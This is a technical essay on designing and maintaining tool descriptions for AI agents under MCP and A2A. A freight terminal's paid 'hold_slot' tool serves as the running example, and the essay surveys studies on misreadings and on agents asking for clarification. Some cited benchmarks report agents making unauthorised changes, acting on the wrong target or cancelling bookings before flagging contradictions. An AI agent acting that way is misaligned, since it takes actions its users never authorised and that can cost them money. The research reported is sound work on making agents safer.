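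The terminal should also test a shorter version: "Reserves a loading slot, at an hourly charge to the carrier, until the carrier confirms or releases it." These 18 words cover the effect, the cost and the duration. If models answer the scenarios equally well with both versions, the shorter one is better. It would also suit harnesses that show the model only a summary at first, where an agent might otherwise choose the tool and plan around free holds before learning about the charge.

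If models continue to misread the tool despite an explicit sentence about cost, the name `hold_slot` is the next thing to change.

The terminal then runs the test panel again, adding a scenario in which a hold is the right choice. An agent that reads so much about charges might avoid holds altogether, and a description that stops every agent from using `hold_slot` would reduce misreadings to zero but make the tool useless. In the new scenario, for example, a carrier must have the 8 a.m. slot, accepts the fee, and won't know until evening which truck it will send.

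### One wording for many models

Models respond differently to the same edit. Faghih and colleagues found that describing a tool as "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it more than four times as often as an otherwise identical tool, while Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often. Usage examples had a stronger effect on several open models, which the researchers attribute to their overlapping base models and training data. A provider that tunes its text on one model may be fitting it to a single model family.

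An average over several models can hide the fact that one of them misreads a description most of the time. Suppose the terminal tests two wordings on six models, with 20 runs each. With wording A, one model treats the hold as free in 17 runs and the other five never do. With wording B, each model treats it as free in 4 runs. Wording A looks better on average, with 17 misreadings in 120 runs compared with 24 for wording B.

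But suppose 15 of the 40 carriers use the model that wording A misleads. If each agent makes mistakes independently at the rate measured for its model, the chance that at least 12 carriers misread the text and jam the yard is 82% with wording A and 9% with wording B. For tools that draw on a shared resource, the terminal should therefore compare the wordings by their worst results, weighted by how many carriers use each model.

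The conflict is smaller for plain facts than for style. Stating who pays should help any model, whereas the effect of a boast or a familiar-sounding name depends on a particular model's learned preferences. The terminal should put the facts in the common description and leave tuning to the carriers, who know which models they run. Hasan and colleagues built software for this that replaces a tool's description on the client's side before it reaches the model. Names fitted to one model, as in PA-Tool, also belong on the client's side.

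### How a change reaches the agents

After the terminal publishes the new text, some agents will keep using the old text for a while. Under MCP, a server can notify clients that its tool list has changed. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) also requires servers to send caching hints with every complete tool list. Model Context Protocol's proposal for these hints describes them as a supplement to notifications, not a replacement.

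The `ttlMs` hint is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat its copy as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines whether different users may share a copy. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit sets `ttlMs` to zero and `cacheScope` to "private" unless the provider chooses otherwise, and clients may ignore both hints.

Suppose the terminal has set `ttlMs` to 86,400,000, which is one day, and publishes the new description at 9:00 on Monday. A client that fetched the list at 8:59 and misses the notification may use the old text until 8:59 on Tuesday. The terminal can shorten the delay by lowering `ttlMs` to 60,000, or one minute, at least a day before the change and raising it again afterwards.

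Some agents will still have the old description after the change is released. An agent in the middle of a long task may have it in its context, and if a carrier replaces descriptions with its own, its version won't include the correction until the carrier updates it.

The quickest way to reach these agents is through the tool's reply. MCP's caching rules cover lists and stored resources but not the results of tool calls, so every agent that holds a slot gets a new reply from the server. The terminal could change that reply to "Slot THU-0800 held for C17. Hourly charges have started. Call release_slot to stop them." The agent would then get the warning while it can still release the slot. The warning should be in the main text of the reply, because some agent frameworks lose information from separate data fields.

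An A2A agent card is a file at a web address. It includes a version string that the provider sets, and the provider's web server can attach an expiry time and a tag that changes with the content. A caller can then check whether its copy is current without downloading the card again. This helps only if the provider changes the version whenever the card's meaning changes, even if the software behind it stays the same. Directories that copied the card also have to refresh their copies.

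Skill files are the most likely to become outdated. Wang and colleagues describe Agent Skills as packages in the agent's file system, so an installed skill is a local copy. When the original is corrected, the copy stays the same until somebody updates it, and the agent gets no warning that the two differ. If a supplier's skill for booking loading slots includes the line "unused holds lapse", it may contradict the terminal's new description for months. Skills should therefore leave facts such as prices and time limits to the tool's current description, and include a version and a date so a carrier can tell how old its copy is.

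### Releasing the change in stages

Wang and colleagues checked descriptions at one point in time and left it to later research to study how descriptions drift after code updates. The advice below is therefore based on the protocol's rules and ordinary software practice, not on experiments with descriptions.

MCP doesn't allow servers to vary their tool lists between connections, so the terminal can't send the new text to a random tenth of connections. It can put the new version on a second server address and ask a few carriers to use it for a week. These carriers should cover every major model family, since five carriers using the same model would mostly repeat one test. The terminal then compares how many holds the two groups leave open. If it serves different lists from one address according to callers' permissions, it should mark them "private" so that a shared gateway doesn't pass one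 group's list to the other.

Each release should change only one thing. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order to help caching. A fixed order also helps the terminal interpret its results, because a new order can change what agents do. The terminal should keep the old text in case the new text causes a worse misreading.

A release needs more care when the tool's behaviour changes along with its description. Suppose holds really were free for two hours and the terminal now wants to charge from the first minute. It should publish the new description first and start charging only after old copies have had time to expire. If it wants to make holds cheaper, it should cut the price first and then change the description. In both cases, an agent with the wrong description expects to pay more than it does, which is usually the safer mistake.

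For a large change, using a new tool name is safer still. The terminal could introduce `paid_hold_slot` and have the old `hold_slot` return an error that explains the replacement. An agent with an old description would then get an error it can act on instead of being charged unexpectedly.

### Signs of a shared misreading in the logs

A call based on a misreading produces no error, so the terminal has to search its logs for a pattern that suggests a misunderstanding, such as a carrier that holds several slots, confirms one and never releases the rest. It should count carriers instead of calls, since one carrier's faulty agent can make hundreds of strange calls.

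Suppose about 10% of the 40 carriers leave a hold open in a normal week. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 10 or more do so in the same week is about 0.5%. An alarm set at 10 carriers would go off by chance about once every four years, and it would go off before the count reached 12, which is enough to jam the yard. The terminal should check the count every day, or every hour after a release.

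What the affected carriers have in common suggests where to look.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated carriers with different models make the same wrong calls | The description | Warn all carriers and fix the text |
| The pattern jumps after a model update, only among that model's users | A new default reading in that model | Test the new model, fix the text and tell its developer |
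| The pattern jumps just after the terminal edits the text | The edit | Restore the old text |
| The pattern continues only among carriers with old copies | Caching, a local replacement or an old skill file | Contact those carriers |
| The affected carriers all use the same client software | The harness or shared instructions | Contact the supplier |

Since the July 2026 version of MCP, requests sent over the web must name the method and tool in their headers. A gateway can therefore count calls to each tool without opening the messages (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The example request in the release announcement also includes the client's name and version. These details help the terminal group carriers by software, but the same client may run different models, and a carrier can switch models without the terminal seeing any difference. The terminal should ask carriers to report which model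 they use and when they switch.

A model update can cause problems even if the description hasn't changed. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which vague prompts caused performance to regress by up to a factor of two between model versions. The terminal should therefore save its scenarios and rerun them whenever a widely used model changes.

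## Moving meaning from text into fields that software can check

The effect of a corrected description still depends on how each model reads it. Providers can reduce this dependence by moving parts of the meaning into fields that ordinary software checks. If an agent misunderstands such a field, the software may then return an error the agent can correct, instead of accepting the request and issuing an invoice.

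The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly in order of effort.

| Change | In `hold_slot` | Misreading it can catch | Misreading that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and units | `hold_hours`, a whole number from 1 to 24 | The agent thinks in minutes and sends 120 | The agent thinks in minutes and sends 20 |
| Closed list of values | `at_end`, either `release` or `keep_and_bill` | Every hold lapses by itself | `release` lets the truck in |
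| Separate tools | `find_slots` for looking, `hold_slot` for reserving | Looking and reserving are one step | A hold is free |
| Declared side effects | `readOnlyHint` set to false | A hold changes nothing | A hold is free |
| Typed result | `price_per_hour` and `currency` in the reply | The hold that just started is free | The price doesn't affect the plan |
| Preview | `quote_hold` returns the price first | The next hold will be free | The price doesn't affect the plan |
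| Shared vocabulary | One definition of "hold" for all terminals | Every terminal means the same as a ticket site | Models misread the common term |

### Types, closed lists and separate tools

`hold_slot` has no parameter for the length of a hold. If the terminal adds a required `hold_hours` parameter and releases the slot when the time is up, every agent has to choose a length. This changes the tool's behavior as well as its definition, and it may be the best fix because it makes the agents' assumption that holds expire correct. At a hypothetical price of $15 an hour, an eight-hour hold costs at most $120, even if the agent forgets it. Agents with the old definition will omit the new parameter and get an error that names it.

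Limits on a number catch some confusion about units. An agent that assumes the unit is minutes and sends 120 gets an error, because the maximum is 24 hours. If it sends 20, it reserves the slot for 20 hours. The unit appears only in the parameter's name, which the model still has to interpret.

Some carriers need a hold that continues until they release it. For them, the terminal can add an `at_end` field whose only permitted values are `release` and `keep_and_bill`. The server rejects anything else, and the name `keep_and_bill` makes it clear that holds cost money.

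A schema can also make one field depend on another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool schemas may now use every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, the standard used to define them. The proposal behind this change lists if/then/else rules among the additions. The terminal's schema could therefore require a spending limit whenever an agent chooses `keep_and_bill`, and the server could release the slot once charges reach that limit.

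Separate tools help keep an agent from causing the wrong effect. The terminal already has different tools for finding, holding and confirming slots. A single `manage_slot` tool would need one description for all three effects.

*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) tested three ways of giving models access to a film-rental database. Four small models attempted 17 tasks with each. One server ran any database query the model wrote, and the models' average score was 0.666 out of 1. A second had five tools for specific business operations, such as summarising a customer's account, and the average was 0.939. A third had four tools that mostly looked up records, with minimal descriptions, and the average was 0.605. Splitting a general tool into several is therefore not enough by itself to improve scores. The five business tools also accepted plain names and film titles, so the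 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Bogliolo also wrote the framework they ran on.

### Declared side effects

MCP has standard fields for side effects, called *tool annotations*. They include four yes-or-no hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which have been part of the protocol since March 2025.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Plausible value for `hold_slot` |
|---|---|---|---|
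| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | false, since a hold adds a reservation |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | true, if a repeated call starts no second charge |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | true | false |

None of these values indicates that a hold costs money or how long it lasts. `destructiveHint` comes closest, but people can disagree about what it covers. The maintainers recommend setting it to false for additive operations, which would include a new reservation, but Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted tools that move money as destructive in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They also found that in 39 of 41 open-source applications and development kits, a destructive hint didn't change whether a person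 had to approve the call.

Servers write their own annotations, which may be mistaken or deliberately false, so clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers agreed to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. They now distinguish hints, which should stay useful even if some servers set them incorrectly, from contracts, whose value depends on being true. Contracts belong in a part of the system that can enforce them. By this test, an annotation could warn that a tool costs money, since the warning would only prompt the client to ask for confirmation, but it could not state the price.

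A statement in a typed field can still be false. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, and judged 9.93% of the pairs inconsistent. Their definition includes undeclared side effects, such as a weather tool that also records users' queries. The original `hold_slot`, with its undeclared bill, would arguably count too.

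Most annotations in use convey little. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on each. Among other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one. `destructiveHint` applies only to tools that change something, and just 12.9% of all tools both change something and set the hint. They also derive eight capabilities that a client needs to keep a long task consistent, such as a reliable way to undo an action. The hints cover only one of these, protection against repeating an action, and cover it only partly.

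Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April 2026, lists four draft proposals for an interest group to discuss. One of them, Tool Resolution, concerns preflight checks, which a client would make before calling a tool. Such a check would suit `hold_slot`, because an annotation applies to the whole tool, while the risk of a hold depends on its length. The changelog for the July version of the protocol includes nothing about annotations.

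### Previews and receipts

The terminal can offer a preflight check of its own without waiting for the protocol. A read-only tool, `quote_hold`, could return the terms before the agent commits to them:

```json
{
  "quote_id": "Q-5521",
  "slot_id": "THU-0800",
  "price_per_hour": 15,
  "currency": "USD",
  "billing": "until_released",
  "valid_until": "2027-03-03T09:10:00Z"
}
```

If `hold_slot` requires a `quote_id`, an agent must receive the current price before it can place a hold, even if its copy of the description is out of date. This adds one extra call.

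Trofimov and Novikov list quotes among the ways to prevent effects that come too early. In their example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. With two quotes, ordinary software could have added up the prices before the agent booked anything. A carrier's harness could compare the terminal's quote with a limit set by the dispatcher, so no model would have to interpret the word "hold".

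They also suggest a "hold with expiry" as a safe, provisional step before a final one. If designers commonly use "hold" this way, agents have one more reason to expect the terminal's holds to lapse.

When a hold begins, the terminal can replace the warning in its reply with a typed receipt containing the price, the start time and the text "billed until released". The tool's definition can include an *output schema* stating the fields and types of the result. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that publishes a schema must follow it, and clients should check results against it. The carrier's harness could then keep its own list of open holds and release any that remain when the task ends, even if the model has failed to keep track of them. Its maintainers also recommend repeating the data as text for older clients, which should help with agent frameworks that lose separate data fields.

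A receipt arrives after the charge has started, so it works best for effects the agent can still undo. For anything irreversible, the terminal needs a preview. Neither guarantees that the model understands, since it can copy a `quote_id` into the next call without considering the price. Trofimov and Novikov derive their remedies by reasoning about possible failures and didn't test whether quotes reduce misreadings.

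### A tool that fixes the whole procedure

A provider can go further and put a whole procedure into the tool, so that the model only chooses the tool and its parameters. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, did this for a physics laboratory that measures the light a semiconductor film emits at different levels of laser power. The analysis fits curves to the peaks and calculates an exponent, b, which describes how steeply the light increases with laser power.

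The researcher responsible for the procedure had never written it down, so the developers asked her thirty questions over two sessions. Seven of her answers contradicted their first version of the tool. The developers had assumed, for example, a different curve shape and a stricter threshold for an acceptable fit.

They then gave the same data and prompt to their own platform and three commercial ones, four times each. The commercial models wrote new analysis code in each run.

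| Platform | Valid results | Exponent b | Spread in peak intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tool | 4 of 4 | 1.025 in every run | under 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | none valid | none valid |

The commercial models varied in their methods as well as their numerical results. GPT-5.5 found one emission peak in its first run and two in the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used the same fitting range twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a necessary unit conversion in every run.

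The comparison favours the typed tool because the tool contained the researcher's choices and the prompt for the other platforms did not. It also covers only one dataset, and the researchers didn't report trying different models with the typed tool, so it can't show whether models from several families would call the tool the same way. Some guidance also stayed in prose, in a skill file with instructions on which tools to call and how to handle errors. Adamidis and colleagues warn that a badly written skill file is worse than none.

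For `hold_slot`, the interview matters as much as the repeatable results. The first version of the tool, with its seven wrong assumptions, would presumably have been just as consistent and given every user the same wrong answer. Moving a procedure into software removes variation between agents, so someone who knows the correct outcome has to check the procedure first.

### How agent languages lost their formal meanings

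Researchers tried to give agents' messages exact meanings long before MCP. KQML, from the 1990s, and the later FIPA-ACL labelled each message with the act it performed, such as asking, telling or requesting, and used formal logic to define these acts. Agents relied on an *ontology* for the content of a message. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the things in a subject area and how they relate. If the terminal and its carriers had shared an ontology that defined a hold as an open-ended paid reservation, software could have worked out that a forgotten hold costs money.

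The ontologies were also the weak point. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), people had to write them by hand and maintain them, and the languages were hard to combine with ordinary web services. The Semantic Web, a project of the 2000s to give web data machine-readable meanings, had similar problems. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026) cite the difficulty of agreeing on ontologies at a large scale and the high cost of annotating data. But they consider the main bottleneck to be the agents, which couldn't reason well enough to produce applications that would justify the effort.

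In their account, meaning was first defined in the agent platform, then in the data, and then in the model. MCP and A2A belong to this last stage. A provider can publish a tool with little more than a name, a schema and a one-sentence description, which makes adoption easy. The forty carriers still share a definition of "hold", but it comes from their models' training rather than from the terminal.

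Yuan and colleagues compared 18 current protocols across three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer defines their form, and the semantic layer helps both sides understand them the same way. They rated three features in each layer as explicitly supported, partly supported, or hardly supported. Thirteen protocols explicitly support message transport. Only two, Agora and PXP, explicitly support all three semantic features: clarification (resolving what a message means), context alignment (maintaining shared background), and verification (checking that an action matches the intended meaning).

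Clarification is especially rare, and at least ten of the protocols hardly support it. Context alignment is more common, and eight support it explicitly. A2A explicitly supports both, while MCP gets the lowest rating on all three semantic features. These ratings are rough judgements based mainly on specifications. MCP lets a server ask the user for missing information, so its rating may seem harsh, but the calling agent can't use that mechanism to ask the terminal what "hold" means. Yuan and colleagues argue that when a protocol lacks these features, developers have to rebuild them in prompts and wrapper code, which makes systems harder to connect and maintain.

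### Attempts to restore a shared vocabulary

Several projects are trying to restore some shared meaning without a complete ontology. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) describes agents in JSON-LD, a format in which a field name can link to a published definition. Two terminals could link to the same definition of a paid hold, and a client could recognise it without comparing the terminals' descriptions. Yuan and colleagues find that ANP explicitly supports context alignment and verification, but has hardly any support for clarification.

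AGNTCY, which began at Cisco and is now under the Linux Foundation, has a standard framework for describing agents' skills, inputs and outputs. The framework includes a taxonomy of skills, which a directory could use to find every agent that reserves loading slots. That would help a carrier find the terminal, but a skill category is too broad to specify who pays for an unused hold.

A2A lets developers add data fields, requirements and operations through extensions. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) listed four official extensions in mid-2026: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. None is a vocabulary for prices or reservations. So these projects provide places for shared definitions, but the freight industry would have to write the ones the terminal needs.

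In MCP, terminals could start with `_meta`, a part of the tool definition for custom data. The maintainers recommend it for trying out an idea before proposing a new annotation. But ready-made clients ignore names they don't recognise, so the carriers would have to adapt their software.

### Whether any schema can settle the meaning

Field names and labels are words too, so agents can misread them, but a schema can still exclude a particular wrong reading if an agent with that reading would send a value that software can reject.

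Suppose `hold_slot` requires `max_charge_usd`, the most that the carrier is willing to pay for the hold. An agent that misreads holds as free may well enter 0. The server then rejects the call and returns the price, so a misreading that used to produce a valid call now produces an error. Another agent might enter 500 as a precaution, without accounting for the cost, but the server can at least stop the hold when the charges reach that amount. For each misreading found in testing, the terminal can add a field in which an agent with that misreading would enter a visibly wrong value.

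Labels in a closed list often fail this test. The terminal's staff take `release` to mean giving up the slot, but releasing cargo means handing it over, so an agent could expect `release` to let the truck in. Both readings produce the same permitted value, so the server can't detect which one an agent meant.

A standard label can spread such a mistake much further. Suppose twenty terminals each choose their own label, and each has a one-in-ten chance of picking one that misleads most models. On average, two terminals will have trouble, and carriers can send their trucks to the others. If all twenty adopt one label with the same one-in-ten chance of being misleading, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all twenty have trouble at once. But one good test of a shared label covers every terminal, and together the terminals can test it on far more models than any could alone.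 They should do so before the label becomes a standard, because changing it later would mean updating twenty servers and every client that relies on it.

Other parts of the meaning will probably stay in prose, because nobody can list every case in advance. For example, the terminal may close for a storm while a carrier is paying for a hold, and no field covers who pays for the hours it is closed. The carrier's agent then has to guess from the description or ask.

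## Making agents ask when a description is unclear

When a description is unclear about who pays for the hours a storm closes the terminal, an agent that asks is safer than one that guesses. To ask, the model has to detect that the text has more than one reading and judge that the difference matters for its next action. It also needs access to someone who knows the answer.

For `hold_slot`, that someone is usually at the terminal, because only the terminal knows what an unconfirmed hold costs. The carrier's own dispatcher knows which truck is urgent and how much the carrier will spend, but has probably never read the terminal's billing rules.

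### Whom the agent can ask

Both protocols have a channel for questions, but the provider's side starts the exchange. In MCP, a server can request more information from the user while it is handling a call, which is called *elicitation*. The harness shows the question, and the user answers or declines. In A2A, a remote agent that can't continue puts the task into the "input required" state, and the task waits until the caller sends another message.

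These channels work well when the provider can detect that something is missing. If a carrier's agent asks a booking agent for "a slot on Thursday" and twelve are available, the booking agent can ask which one. But an agent that mistakenly thinks there is no charge for holding a slot sends a complete, valid call, so the terminal has no reason to ask for clarification.

The terminal could still use elicitation for every hold, with a question such as "This hold costs $15 an hour until you release it. Continue?" The dispatcher would then see the price however the model had interpreted the description. But people get used to approving. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. The terminal should probably ask only about long holds and holds by carriers that already have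 several slots.

The terminal can add a help tool for questions that start with the calling agent. HKU SPACE's *MCP tool design*, a tutorial by two Amazon Web Services employees, builds two kinds for a service that searches school materials. The first looks up stored facts. The agent names the search fields it is unsure about, and the tool returns each field's permitted values and their meanings. The second sends a teacher's request, in ordinary words, to a language model that the provider has chosen and tested. The model returns recommended search settings with a reason for each, and the calling agent then runs the search itself.

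According to the tutorial, the second kind kept results stable when the calling model changed, while weaker models gave inconsistent results without it. The tutorial gives no measurements to support this, and the provider pays for every answer. The tutorial also notes that agents may skip the lookup tool when a request seems straightforward. An agent that is sure holds are free would skip it too.

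### How often agents ask about unclear requests

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what agents do with incomplete information. It adapts 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and scheduling meetings. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location.

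They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Software checked separately whether the agent finished the original task and whether it kept to the original constraints. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Information | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
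| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing. When constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. A user who checked only whether the work was done would have missed almost all of this effect.

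The 73 points need careful interpretation because agents could not have known some of the rules they broke. In the scheduling task, the version with missing constraints omits the ban on opening protected files and even invites the agent to use any material that "appears useful", so an agent that opens those files is hardly at fault. But the carriers are in much the same position, since the terminal will bill them for breaking a rule that its description never mentioned.

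Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the answer would have restored all the missing information. Even so, success with unclear constraints rose by only about 3 points, and compliance reached 30.1%. Answers would mainly have helped agents finish tasks, especially when the goal was missing, but would have prevented few violations because agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear.

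The rate at which agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. The standard deviation of the average rates was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Most of the spread between harnesses comes from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with a gap, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

Ordinary scoring hides the value of asking because it counts an agent that stops to ask and gets no reply as a failure. NullClaw's average success rate was 2.3 points below that of Codex, another of the harnesses, but 6.4 points above it in the estimate where questions were answered. A carrier that chooses its harness by completed tasks may therefore pick one that guesses more often.

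Ji and colleagues found that the model had a stronger effect. They tested coding agents on software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old code branches or undoing a release. For each of 69 kinds of job, they wrote 32 versions of the request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. In the OpenCode harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Haiku asked about as often in Claude Code, at 44.5%. The harness still made a difference for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in OpenCode.

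Ji and colleagues suspect that a model asks more often when the harness offers a dedicated tool for asking the user, which would help reconcile the two studies. If they are right, a harness without such a tool can suppress a model's tendency to ask, but adding the tool won't do much for a model that has no such tendency. Agent developers can supply the tool, but they should also check how often each of their models asks for clarification.

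In this study, agents touched the wrong object or did more than the request required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness (27.0% to 46.3% of all runs). The main cause was an unclear target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the request named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several.

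*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how 11 models handled 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and ambiguity was again the greatest danger. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. On ambiguous tasks like this one, any change the agent made before asking counted as a violation. On the other tasks, a violation meant making a change the user hadn't authorised. Models committed violations in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of runs on the others. The rate for individual models on ambiguous tasks ranged from 20.0% to 62.2%.

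All of these models were instructed to ask a short question if the request was ambiguous. This evidently didn't help enough, perhaps because a model has to notice an ambiguity before it can follow the instruction. The results fit this explanation. Models acted without asking in 10.6% of runs when the target stood mostly alone, and in 76.1% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring series, although the second figure comes from only eight tasks.

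### Whether agents ask more when more is at stake

An agent doesn't have to ask about every gap, but it would make sense to ask more often when a mistake could do more harm. The agents Ji and colleagues tested mostly didn't do this. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the job affected a contained system and in 64.0% when it affected a shared one where a mistake couldn't be undone.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found the same insensitivity in 17 models. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, but the agent should carry out one and should refuse the other or ask a question about it. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. Among tasks of the second kind, they held back on 58.5% of those that required a change, such as sending an email, and 61.8% of those that required only a report,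 so the prospect of changing something didn't make them more careful.

Several models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent that reserves four slots before asking about the price makes a similar mistake, although it can still release the slots.

The models in these two studies are older or smaller than the best ones available in December 2026. Newer ones may ask more often, but Liu and colleagues give some reason not to count on it. Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back from one generation to the next, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it, though they got better at completing tasks.

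### How far this applies to descriptions

Most of these tests make the user's request unclear, while the `hold_slot` problem lies in the provider's text. The difference matters because the user can usually clarify a request but not a description, and because an unclear request often comes with visible alternatives, such as two emails with the same subject, that give the agent something definite to ask about. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more as the target became less certain, but not consistently more as the intended action became vaguer. They explain that a vague intention, unlike an uncertain target, suggests no particular question.

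Nothing in the carrier's context lists "free" and "billed" as alternatives, so agents are probably less likely to ask what a hold costs than to ask which email the user means. None of these studies measured this.

AM-Bench comes somewhat closer, because some of its versions also change tool descriptions. In the complete scheduling task, one tool's description includes a warning that the tool exposes private information and isn't needed. In the version with missing constraints, the description is only "Open the readiness profile for this task." The request also changes between these versions, so it's unclear from the results how much the description contributed.

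In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave five models a choice between two tools with near-identical descriptions. Some models often chose one without comment, while others more often asked which one the user wanted. So models also differ in how readily they ask when the request is clear but the tool list isn't, and a provider shouldn't assume that because one model in its test panel is cautious, the others are too.

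### Training a model to list the possible readings

Telling a model to ask for clarification does little if it identifies only one reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to write out the possible readings before settling on one. In one of their examples, a film database is searched for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model writes out both readings and gives a query for each.

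They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on whether the question was really ambiguous:

- For an ambiguous question, it was the share of the valid answers that the model found. Finding one of two earned 0.5.
- For a clear question, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct. Adding one needless alternative to the right answer also earned 0.5.

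The first reward alone would teach a model to treat every input as ambiguous, and the second alone would teach it to give one answer and stop. The training data needed only the valid answers, not explanations of the readings or sample questions to the user, which makes it easier to collect.

The table gives the percentage of ambiguous questions for which a model found every valid answer. The small model is Qwen3 4B and the large one has 235 billion parameters.

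| Method | Database questions | Questions about a passage | New database questions, from a collection not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, instructed to list readings | 3.8 | 45.5 | 9.3 |
| Large model, instructed to list readings | 18.3 | 45.5 | 38.2 |
| Small model, trained to copy sample answers | 58.8 | 20.3 | 9.1 |
| Small model, trained with the two rewards | 74.1 | 61.0 | 49.1 |

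The last column is the most encouraging for tool descriptions. Copying sample answers taught the model almost nothing it could use on another collection, but the rewards seem to have taught it to look for alternatives more generally. Saparina and Lapata also found that drawing several separate answers from a model didn't recover the missing readings, which fits the evidence that models have strong default readings.

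The trained model still listed too many readings. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct, about the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing extra readings is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. For an agent, each extra reading could lead to a needless question, so the harness needs a way to filter them.

One way for an agent to decide whether to ask is to make a plan under each reading of the description and compare the plans. Suppose the carrier needs one slot and will confirm it within ten minutes. The agent would hold the same slot whether or not holds are free, so it has little reason to ask. If it also wants three spare slots, the plans differ, because it wouldn't keep the spares overnight without a good reason if holds cost money. That difference gives it a reason to ask.

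Nobody appears to have tried this training on tool descriptions. It also suits ambiguous descriptions better than incomplete ones. A model can find two ways to attach "with a 20M budget" because the words allow both, but the description of `hold_slot` doesn't mention money at all. To cover omissions, model developers would need training examples in which the right response is to say that the description doesn't give the price.

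### The case against relying on questions

Questions take time, and an agent that keeps interrupting its dispatcher will soon lose its users, but an agent can ask well without asking often. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent at work and ask the user questions. They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. Uninformative questions and staying silent both earned no reward.

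Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4% without questions to 14.9% with them. After training, it asked only 1.3 questions per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. Across five agent models, the trained version improved success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average. These are modest gains on hard tasks, with a simulated user who always replied, but they suggest that the quality of the questions matters more than their number.

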